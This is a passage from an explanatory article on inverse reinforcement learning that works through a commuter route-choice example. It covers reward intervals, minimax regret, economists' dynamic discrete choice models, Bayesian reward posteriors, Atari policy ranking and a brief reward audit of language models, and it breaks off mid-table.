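1. Estimate the visitation distribution of each policy involved by counting how often each state and action occurs at each step in its recorded trajectories.
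2. Explore each environment in which someone gave a demonstration to estimate its transition probabilities. The algorithm needs these to calculate the best possible return there, and so to check whether a reward puts the demonstrator close enough to it.
3. Search the feasible set for the reward that gives the smallest gap and the one that gives the largest.
4. Report the middle of the interval and half its width.

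The third step alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting a multiplier for each constraint. The reward changes slightly in the direction that lowers the gap (or raises it, when looking for M). Each multiplier grows while the reward violates its constraint, which pushes later rewards back towards the feasible set. The algorithm averages the rewards from all the rounds. Because the problem is convex, it can't get stuck at an end point that is only a local optimum.

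Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error is at most the true worst error plus ε, and the reported worst error is within ε of the true one. The reported order is therefore correct with high probability if the estimate is further from zero than the reported worst error plus 2ε.

The number of recorded trajectories needed for each policy is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

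S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ξ²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The number of exploratory trajectories has an extra factor of up to about S. The margin ξ measures how much room the constraints leave, since the theorem assumes that some reward satisfies all of them with at least ξ to spare. With 12 states, three actions and five steps, setting both ε and ξ to 0.1 gives more than a billion trajectories. This is an upper bound, so a real problem may need far fewer.

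The assumption about ξ fails if a demonstrator is exactly optimal. Nobody can do better than the best possible return, so no reward can satisfy the constraint with room to spare. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the commuter unless the analyst allows some tolerance. With a tolerance of one minute, w can be as high as 11/3. The gap between C and B then runs from 5 to −2.33, and the gap between A and B from 10 to −1. So even the comparison between A and B, which exact optimality had settled in A's favor, is now open.

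### A test on a small road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated three-lane road. Each position in a lane holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, and a driver makes five moves, each time going left, staying in lane or going right. A simulated person called Alice gets a reward of 0.7 from each ball, 0.1 from each square and 0.2 from each triangle. The task is to find out how much she prefers always going right to always going left, and the true gap is 0.39.

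They generated six pieces of feedback consistent with her reward: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. After 1,200 rounds, Rob-ReL put the gap between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst possible error of 0.82 and an actual error of 0.19. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have led to an error of about 1.64, the full width of the interval.

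The interval includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. The estimate has the right sign, but a person with a different feasible reward could have given the same answers and preferred going left. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it shows how to calculate the interval but doesn't test estimation from data.

A seventh question could settle the order. If Alice said directly that she preferred always going right, the interval would shrink to between 0 and 1.02. The estimate would become 0.51 with a worst error of 0.51, so the size of her preference would still be very uncertain.

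Most people who collect preferences don't ask about the exact pair they will later need to compare, but preferences also help more generally. A reward with the right optimal policy might still give two very unequal policies the same score. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that requiring the reward to reproduce a ranking of trajectories can separate such policies.

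When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference cuts the feasible set with a plane and discards one side. Brown and colleagues show that k random cuts are enough to remove 1 − 2^(−k) of its volume, so seven remove just over 99 per cent. But volume is a poor guide to whether a particular comparison is settled. That depends on whether the whole feasible set lies on one side of the boundary where the two policies tie, and a large set can meet this condition when a tiny one does not.

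### Choosing while the order is open

People sometimes have to act before the comparison is settled, as the commuter must choose between B and C if route A closes tomorrow. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret under a given reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. Its maximum regret is the largest regret over the feasible set, which is the largest M in any comparison of a rival with that policy.

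Most earlier work on uncertain decision processes used the maximin rule, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. The table shows how the two rules differ once A has closed.

| Policy | Worst return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | −30 | 5 |
| Always C | −31.67 | 1.67 |
| C three days in four, otherwise B | −31.25 | 1.25 |

Maximin selects B because it has no toll, so its return doesn't depend on w. But if the commuter doesn't mind tolls, B wastes five minutes a day. Minimax regret selects a policy of taking C on three days in four, and whatever w is, no other policy is more than 1.25 minutes better on average. Regan and Boutilier argue that regret is the more intuitive measure because it counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

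Regret is harder to compute than maximin, which can be solved backwards one step at a time. Solving for regret that way would let the worst-case reward change from step to step. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a short list of difficult cases, each a reward paired with its best policy. They find the policy with the smallest regret on the list, search for the feasible reward under which this policy does worst, and add that case to the list. They stop when the new case causes no more regret than those already listed. In their tests, the method needed relatively few cases, but finding each one could be slow.

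They use the result to decide what to ask next. A typical question is whether the reward for some action is at least b, which the analyst can turn into a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. The aim is to reduce maximum regret, so there is no point in refining parts of the reward that don't affect the decision. For the commuter, the most useful question is whether they would pay two euros to save five minutes. B and C tie when w is 2.5, so either answer settles their order. Asking about five euros for the same five minutes is less useful. A yes would put w at 1 or less and settle the order, but a no would leave w anywhere from 1 to 10/3, and either option could still be better.

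### What economists infer from repeated choices

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They infer preferences from the choices people make over time among a limited set of actions, mainly to answer counterfactual questions, such as how people would act after a change that has never been tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had changed too little for economists to predict from past reactions alone what lowering it would do, so researchers inferred car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol made most Danes better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

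Their standard model, Rust's model with random shocks, gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy IRL. People who choose this way leave far fewer comparisons open than an optimal commuter does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an analyst can use the logarithm of each action's probability as if it were the reward. Every policy's value is then off by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is correct. This follows from the earlier formula for the log-probabilities along a trajectory, because luck averages to zero under any policy.

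For the commuter who takes A, B and C on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of days, this again puts B ahead of C by 0.69. The interval between m and M has shrunk to a single number, with no need for features or a unique reward, but the result now depends on the behavioural model that has replaced exact optimality. It also requires the right discount factor and a comparison of the policies under the traffic conditions in which the commuter made the choices. As *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts, Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't determine the discount factor, so it must come from outside the choice data or from further assumptions.

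The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of observations, and van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for it. For a large problem, the analyst might use machine learning to estimate the probabilities of actions and transitions. These estimates are usually biased, which biases a policy value calculated from them. Their method uses the same trajectories to calculate a correction that removes the main part of the bias. If the remaining errors are small enough, the confidence interval narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. The method assumes that the person takes every available action with at least some minimum probability.

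These confidence intervals cover estimation error, whereas the interval from m to M covers identification error and doesn't narrow with more data of the same kind.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows more generally that data may determine a counterfactual even when they can't determine the model. The paper studies changes to people's rewards and to the choices available. Suppose the council closes route A to a commuter whose choices vary in the way described above. The model predicts that the commuter will take B on two-thirds of days and C on the rest. Every reward that fits the choices gives the same fall in average return, 1.04, which is equivalent to about 68 seconds at the weights inferred earlier.

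The evidence does not settle other counterfactuals, and for these economists report a range, much as Lazzati and Metelli do. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show that the possible values of a single number, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, form an interval whose endpoints can be calculated.

Counterfactuals are harder to settle when people respond to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that even adding a known amount to each player's reward can have effects that the data don't determine. A new toll, for example, would change other drivers' routes, and the resulting traffic would affect the commuter much like a change in the transition probabilities.

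### When normalisation is harmless

To get a single reward from choice data, economists usually impose a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general normalisation that fixes the average reward under a chosen reference policy in each state. Under either one, exactly one reward fits the observed choices.

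*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a test for whether a normalisation does any harm. A normalisation picks one reward from each group of rewards that are indistinguishable under the model. The answer to a question is independent of that choice only if every reward in the group gives the same answer. If they give different answers, the precision of the result comes from the normalisation and not from the model.

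Three ways of setting the zero point for the commuter with varied choices show the difference. The last two columns give C's return after two possible improvements, one that adds exactly 1 to its return and one that cuts its cost by 10 per cent.

| Zero point | B | C | C plus 1 | C with 10% lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B scores zero | 0 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −1.61 | −2.30 | −1.30 | −2.07 |
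| No minutes and no euros scores zero | −27.51 | −28.20 | −27.20 | −25.38 |

B leads C by 0.69 in every row, so the normalisation doesn't affect that comparison. Adding 1 to C's return puts C ahead of B by 0.31 in every row. But cutting C's cost by 10 per cent leaves it behind B in the first two rows and puts it well ahead in the third, because the size of that cut depends on where zero is, which the choices don't reveal.

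Economists have found the same pattern in models of firms. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that normalisation is harmless when a policy adds a known amount to profits. For other changes, it can bias the estimated effect enough to reverse its sign.

Percentage comparisons are especially unreliable. C's return is 2.5 per cent lower than B's in the last row and 43 per cent lower in the middle row, and the percentage is meaningless in the first row. Gao finds that welfare levels also generally depend on the normalisation, but that changes in welfare measured in money do not in the most common choice model. If the commuter's welfare includes the shocks, closing route A lowers it by ln(10/3), or 1.20. Dividing this by the weight on a euro, 2.639, gives a loss of 46 cents a drive, whatever zero point and scale the analyst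 chooses.

A normalisation can also be a claim about the world, as when an analyst believes that a return of zero means no driving and no tolls. Only the last row is then acceptable, and the 10 per cent question has an answer. Gao allows for this by grouping rewards only if they satisfy all of the model's assumptions as well as fit the data. But if a normalising assumption is false, the model can fit the choices perfectly and still give wrong answers. This is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption that a reference action has a known reward "far from innocuous".

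If a person always acts optimally, no normalisation can settle a comparison that the evidence leaves open. For example, giving every departure a penalty of 1 makes B and C tie, but only because the analyst chose equal penalties.

The choice of unit can change which route the middle of an interval favours. Suppose a survey shows that the commuter who always takes A values a euro at 1.9 minutes or more. The gap between C and B then lies between 1.2 and −1.67 minutes, and the middle of this interval, −0.23, favours B. In euros, the same gap lies between 0.63 and −0.50, and the middle, 0.07, favours C. The signs differ because converting minutes to euros means dividing by w, which differs at the two ends. Dividing by a positive number never changes which route is ahead under a given reward, so a settled comparison stays settled in either unit. For an open comparison, the analyst has to decide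 whether to limit the possible error in minutes or in euros, and the drives along A provide no basis for that decision.

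## Putting probabilities on the candidate rewards

The smallest and largest possible gaps don't reflect how plausible each feasible reward is. One end of the interval comes from setting w, the number of minutes a euro is worth to the commuter, to zero. This would mean the commuter doesn't mind tolls, which an analyst may think very unlikely. Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability, so the analyst can say how likely C is to be better than B even when the evidence is consistent with either being better.

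### From prior to posterior

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before the analyst has seen any behaviour. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward, to give the posterior:

P(r | data) ∝ P(data | r) × P(r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood is based on the assumption that the person chooses in the noisily rational way described earlier, making worse mistakes less often. The parameter α measures how consistent the person is.

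Suppose the analyst considers only w = 2 and w = 3, thinks them equally likely, and sets α to 1 with returns in minutes. The model gives route A a probability of 94 per cent if w = 2 and 67 per cent if w = 3. One drive along A therefore raises the probability of w = 2 from 50 to 58 per cent, and ten drives raise it to 97 per cent. If α is 10, both rewards give A a probability above 99.99 per cent, and ten drives leave the probability of w = 2 at 50 per cent. How much the analyst learns from the same drives depends on how often the analyst expects the commuter to make mistakes.

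With more than a few candidates, the posterior is hard to calculate exactly. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible rewards that visits each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs the optimal policy for a new reward. They save time by starting from the previous optimal policy, which usually needs only small changes.

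### Three ways to rank

Every reward in the posterior gives each policy an expected return, so each policy has a distribution of values. An analyst can rank policies by the mean of this distribution, by the probability that one beats another, or by a low quantile, such as the value that a policy exceeds with 95 per cent probability. The table compares B and C, with A closed, when every w from 0 to 10/3 is equally likely.

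| Measure | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −30 | −28.33 |
| Probability of being the better route | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Return exceeded with 95% probability | −30 (certain) | −31.33 |
| Loss against the better route, exceeded with 5% probability | 4.67 | 1.33 |

The criteria in the last two rows are both pessimistic, but they favour different routes. They differ in the same way as maximin and minimax regret did earlier, except that they leave out the most extreme 5 per cent of cases.

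The mean is the easiest of the three measures to compute. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its mean value equals its value under the posterior's mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss. The other two measures require the whole posterior.

The probability that one route is better does not measure how much better it is. If w were 2.4 with probability 0.6 and 3.3 with probability 0.4, C would probably be the better route, yet B would be better on average by about half a minute. The mean, however, depends on the unit. In euros, C's lead over B is 5/w − 2, and its mean under the uniform prior is infinite, because a commuter who hardly minds tolls would pay almost anything to save five minutes. The probability that C is better is 0.75 in either unit.

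### How much the prior decides

If the commuter always acts optimally, daily drives along A have a likelihood of 1 for every w between 0 and 10/3 and 0 for any larger w. The drives therefore rule out values above 10/3 and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining values unchanged from the prior. The comparison of B and C then depends on which quantity the analyst gave a uniform prior.

| Uniform quantity | Probability that C is better | Mean lead of C (minutes) | Lead exceeded with 95% probability |
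|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per euro, w | 0.75 | 1.67 | −1.33 |
| Toll weight's share of the two weights | 0.93 | 3.19 | −0.43 |
| Each weight separately, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 3.00 | −0.19 |

In the second row, B and C tie when the toll weight's share is 5/7, and the feasible range ends at 10/13. Dividing 5/7 by 10/13 gives 0.93. All three priors look neutral and fit the drives equally well. A prior that puts most of its weight on w between 2.5 and 10/3 fits them just as well, but it would make B the likely winner.

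More drives along A don't help us choose between these priors if the commuter is exactly optimal. But if the commuter makes mistakes at the rate α = 1 implies, ten drives along A raise the first two probabilities to 0.97 and 0.99. The priors then nearly agree, because a commuter for whom A and B were almost tied would probably have taken B at least once. This inference is reliable only if the assumption about mistakes is accurate.

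The main objection to putting probabilities on rewards is that someone who reads that C is better with probability 0.93 can't tell whether the figure comes from a hundred informative choices or from a decision to spread probability evenly over shares. An interval from −1.67 to 5 minutes is less convenient, but it shows that the drives don't determine whether C is better. Reporting the interval next to the probabilities from several priors would show how much those probabilities depend on the prior.

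Avoiding probabilities doesn't necessarily avoid a prior, though. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. A stated prior can at least be informative. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states hardly matter, and a Beta prior when a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations. For the commuter, a survey of how other people in the city value their time would be a better starting point than any of the uniform priors.

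### Averaging without favouring any policy

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also look for a neutral prior in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They want to choose a policy for a new environment when the demonstrations fit many rewards. They think picking an arbitrary feasible reward is too optimistic and preparing for the worst one can be too conservative, so they average over the feasible set.

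They first show that the usual prior, which is uniform over rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. Their example has two states. In the first, a person can stay or move to the second, where there are two actions that both keep them there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior should make each one optimal a quarter of the time. With a discount factor close to 1, the policy that stays in the first state and would take the first action in the second is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards. Staying is optimal only if its reward is higher than the rewards of both actions in the second state, so the prior favours moving before the analyst has observed any behaviour.

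Their alternative limits V and the penalties from Zhao and colleagues' recipe instead of limiting the reward itself. By adjusting the limits on V for each policy, they give every deterministic policy the same share of the prior. The average of the feasible rewards under this prior, which they call the centroid, has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and deterministic, then after rescaling the centroid is

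r(s, a) = 1 if the expert takes a in s, and 0 if not

for every state that the expert visits. An analyst can calculate it from demonstrations alone, without sampling rewards or knowing the transition probabilities.

For the commuter's single choice at home, B and C tie under the centroid, as they did earlier under equal penalties, because the prior treats the penalties for all untaken actions alike. The two-feature priors favoured C because they allowed only rewards based on minutes and euros, a restriction this prior doesn't have.

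If people choose in the noisy way that maximum causal entropy assumes, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, which is the same reward that van der Laan and colleagues use. Averaging doesn't change any ranking in this case, because the choices already determine every comparison of policies in that environment.

The neutral prior depends on the environment, so a new road would change the analyst's prior about what the commuter wants. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this may look odd. They use the prior only to choose a policy and don't claim that real rewards follow it. They also show that the prior may stop treating policies equally once the environment changes.

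### Bounds on how much a policy loses

The best argument for probabilities is that worst-case bounds can be too wide to act on, since they may depend on a reward that hardly anyone has. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a bound on a policy's loss that ignores the least likely rewards. This loss equals Regan and Boutilier's regret.

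The method draws rewards from the posterior, calculates the policy's loss under each, and sorts the losses. With 1,000 draws, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95 per cent Value at Risk, a term from finance for the level that the loss stays below with 95 per cent probability. The method uses the 961st instead to allow for the limited number of draws, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the bound is high enough. This confidence covers only sampling error, not a bad prior or a wrong behavioural model. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, although successive steps of a random walk are not.

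Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. With a single demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded the loss by 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same set over which their prior was uniform, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is badly wrong. They did test a wrong α. When demonstrators took a random action 20 per cent of the time, setting α to 50 often made the bounds too low, while values between 1 and 10 worked well.

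Brown and Niekum tested ranking directly in a driving simulation. The analyst saw one demonstration of 100 moves in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They then compared three policies over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% Value at Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
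| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The probabilistic bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration, and the safe driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did.

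The worst-case bound is a weak baseline, though, because it covers every possible set of weights, including ones under which the demonstrator drove badly. Lazzati and Metelli's interval from the previous section would exclude many of those. So the experiment shows the value of using the demonstrator's choices, but not that probabilities are better than a worst case restricted to feasible rewards.

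An analyst can also use the bound to decide what data to collect. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a robot that requests the demonstrations expected to reduce its policy's Value at Risk.

### Ranking policies for Atari games

Standard Bayesian IRL is too slow for video games because it has to find the optimal policy for each sampled reward, which can take more than ten hours on a graphics processor. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which avoids this step by replacing the likelihood of actions with the Bradley-Terry-Luce probability of preferences between whole trajectories. This probability depends only on the trajectories' returns.

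A neural network first learns to describe each game screen with 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The analyst adds up each demonstration's features once, so evaluating a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, from which a laptop can sample 100,000 rewards in about five minutes. Multiplying a policy's average feature counts by the sampled weights then gives its value under all the sampled rewards at once.

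Brown and colleagues saved a game-playing program at four stages of its training and checked whether the posterior ranked the stages correctly. It did in the shooting game Beam Rider, but they noticed that better players also survived longer. A reward function that gave a small positive value for each moment of play could have produced the same ranking. They therefore added a policy that keeps the game going by doing nothing until the emulator stops it.

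| Beam Rider policy | Average score | Average steps | Mean predicted return | Return exceeded with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Stage 2 | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Stage 3 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| Stage 4 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

Ranking by the mean puts the idle policy first, although it never scores. Its mean return is only about 0.001 per step, but this adds up over nearly 100,000 steps. Under the posterior, an idle step could be slightly good or slightly bad, and the length of the game multiplies that uncertainty too. Ranking by the pessimistic quantile therefore puts the idle policy far below the others.

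The same quantile was misleading in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The comparison included a policy that was trained on the most probable reward and played extremely well, and an idle policy that never released the ball.

| Breakout policy | Average score | Mean | 95% level | Mean after two more rankings | 95% level after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
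| Stage 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Stage 2 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Stage 3 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Stage 4 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on inferred reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the best policy had the lowest quantile, and the idle policy had a higher one than stage 1. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so none had reached the upper bricks, and the posterior was still uncertain about whether hitting them was good. A low quantile shows that a policy does things the demonstrations don't cover, which can mean cheating or unusual skill. Brown and colleagues then added one game by the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. Both measures then ordered all six policies correctly, but the added games came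 from the same two policies that the posterior had misjudged.

The posterior could also rank individual trajectories. In a test on four recorded Beam Rider games of 1,000 steps each, both the mean and the quantile ranked the games in order of score. In one of the games, the player moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything. Since all four games had the same length, the reward must have reflected something besides survival.

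### Auditing a language model's reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied the same approach to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the target reward, then tried to infer that reward from the model's output. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's as preferred. They modeled the inferred reward as a weighted sum of features from the language model, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Bradley-Terry-Luce likelihood.

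The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in about 75 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. On a second task, which targeted helpfulness, both figures were about 73 per cent.

When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward under the posterior was again more informative than its mean. The variance separated the affected completions from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean reward had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier was close to chance. The variance also rose with a completion's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This correlation is weaker evidence of an accurate posterior than it may seem, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features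 whether or not the posterior is accurate.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They present the shrinking posterior as evidence that the reward has become less ambiguous. For the smaller Llama model, the logarithm of the posterior's volume was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent, but the reward became better at telling toxic from harmless texts one at a time. With the same data, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in one round or five, so a difference this large must come from different amounts of data or from their approximation, which treats the weights as independent and can make a posterior look too certain.

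## What the comparison assumes about the person's behaviour

Single gaps, intervals and posterior probabilities all depend on a behavioural model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. The model is misspecified if it doesn't match how the person actually behaves. More data of the same kind won't correct this and can make an analyst more confident in a wrong ranking.

The commuter takes routes A, B and C on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of days, and the maximum entropy calculation put B ahead of C by 0.69. Getting from those frequencies to that ranking takes four premises:

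1. The same reward lies behind all the recorded drives.
2. The reward has the form the analyst assumes, such as a weighted sum of minutes and euros.
3. The commuter acts on it in the assumed way, taking routes with higher returns exponentially more often.
4. The analyst knows which routes the commuter considers, what the commuter believes about them and how far ahead the commuter looks.

Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple model can get all of this right, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. A mistake in the model matters for a ranking to the extent that it can change the ranking.

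### A stable reward of the right form

Suppose the commuter got a pay rise in July. They took A, B and C on 68, 30 and 2 per cent of days in the first half of the year, and on 72, 10 and 18 per cent in the second half. The averages for the year are again 70, 20 and 10. B's inferred reward was 2.71 higher than C's before the rise and has been 0.59 lower since. The pooled data still rank B above C, which is wrong for next month.

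An analyst who suspects a change like this can split the record by date. Influences that vary from one choice to the next are harder to find. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values.

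The form of the reward matters too, since adding a feature can cast doubt on a comparison that seemed settled. Ranking by expected return also assumes that people don't mind risk, although Skalse and Abate note that they often do. The free road R takes as long as B on average, but a commuter who hates being late will avoid it. An analyst who assumes the commuter is indifferent to risk has to explain this some other way, perhaps as a dislike of the road itself, and will then score R too low even on clear days.

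### Routes the commuter didn't consider

The lead of 0.69 assumes that the commuter considers all three routes every day. Suppose instead that C comes to mind on only 40 per cent of days. To reach 10 per cent overall, the commuter must take C on a quarter of those days. The other three-quarters divide between A and B in the usual ratio of 7 to 2, which gives B 16.7 per cent. When all three routes compete, then, the commuter takes C 1.5 times as often as B:

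G(C) − G(B) = ln (25 / 16.7) ≈ 0.41

The same frequencies now put C ahead. The inferred value of a euro falls from 2.9 minutes to 1.7, which also affects comparisons with roads the commuter has never driven.

B and C tie if the commuter considers C on 55 per cent of days. If the commuter considers C on fewer than about 23 per cent of days, C would be the best of the three routes, even though the commuter takes A seven times as often. C would then need some other attraction, such as a better view, because nobody who dislikes both driving time and tolls could rank C first, A second and B third.

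The frequencies fit any share from 10 to 100 per cent, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as the commuter's choices on mornings when a navigation app showed all three routes. The analyst also needs to know why C doesn't come to mind. If the commuter tried it once and disliked it, ignoring it is a sign of preference, and correcting for limited consideration would overstate how much the commuter likes C. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes about a person's options, which according to Skalse and Abate can be catastrophic in some cases.

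### What the commuter believes

People choose based on what they expect to happen. If the commuter wrongly thinks that R is jammed on three days out of four, they will expect the drive to take 40 minutes and will rarely choose R. An analyst who assumes that the commuter knows the true odds will conclude that something about R is as unpleasant as ten extra minutes of driving, and will rank R far below B. But a commuter who cares only about time and money would rank the two equally if they knew the true odds.

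Rawat and Rust show why the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor can't all be inferred from behaviour. With ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities give 20 independent numbers, but by their count the reward differences, beliefs and discount factor contain 321 unknowns. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

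Occasionally the reward is known, and the analyst can infer the person's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. An analyst studying a commuter can't assume the reward in this way, because the reward is what the analyst wants to find out.

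### How far ahead the commuter looks

Suppose the toll company sends its bill at the end of the month, and the commuter gives later costs half their weight. A euro is worth three minutes to them, but they choose as if it were worth one and a half. The analyst therefore infers 1.5 minutes per euro and rates C two minutes better than B. Under the commuter's own long-run reward, B is better by one minute.

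IRL usually assumes a constant discount factor, γ. Skalse and Abate point to a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently after that. A commuter who discounts this way might plan in the evening to take B, then take C in the morning when the five extra minutes are about to start. The plan and the drive imply opposite rankings of B and C, and the analyst has to decide which one reflects what the commuter wants.

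A horizon that is too short can nevertheless help when data are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an analyst who has m state-action pairs from an expert with discount factor γ₀ and infers the reward using a smaller γ. With rewards between 0 and R, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in value compared with the expert is at most

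2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(S × N / 2δ) / 2m) + R × (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

S is the number of states, and N is the number of different policies that could be optimal under γ. A longer horizon allows more policies, and a small dataset can fit the wrong one, so the first term grows with γ. The second term is the error from planning with the wrong horizon, and it disappears when γ reaches γ₀. The total may be smallest at an intermediate γ, so Xu and colleagues choose the horizon by cross-validation. They report that experiments on four tasks support the analysis.

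The bound is very loose. If γ₀ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R, and the second term alone is 90R when γ is 0.9. The bound explains why one error grows as the other shrinks, but it does little to show how large either is. Like inverse learning error, the loss also does not indicate the order of B and C.

Another risk in ranking is that an analyst might infer a reward with one discount factor and calculate returns with another. Potential shaping cancels only if the two match. Suppose the potential is 10 at the bridge on route A and 0 elsewhere, and the reward is inferred with a discount factor of 0.5. Shaping then adds 5 on entering the bridge and subtracts 10 on leaving it. If the analyst calculates returns with the same discount factor, the later 10 counts as 5 and the changes cancel. Without discounting, shaping lowers A's return by 5 compared with the other routes, although the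 rewards with and without shaping fit the commuter's behaviour equally well.

### How people judge part of a trip

Preference data need a behavioural model as well. The usual one assumes that people compare two trajectory segments by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best decisions. When transitions are certain, it is

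regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the best return still available from a state. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the usual model favours the first. Regret favours the second, because it takes into account where each car ends up.

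The models agree on two complete routes from home to work but can differ on stretches of road. Suppose a euro is worth three minutes to the commuter, so that B is really one minute better than C, and the best return from home is −29 on A.

| Stretch | Minutes | Tolls (euros) | Sum of rewards | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to the bridge on A | 8 | 3 | −17 | −12 | 0 |
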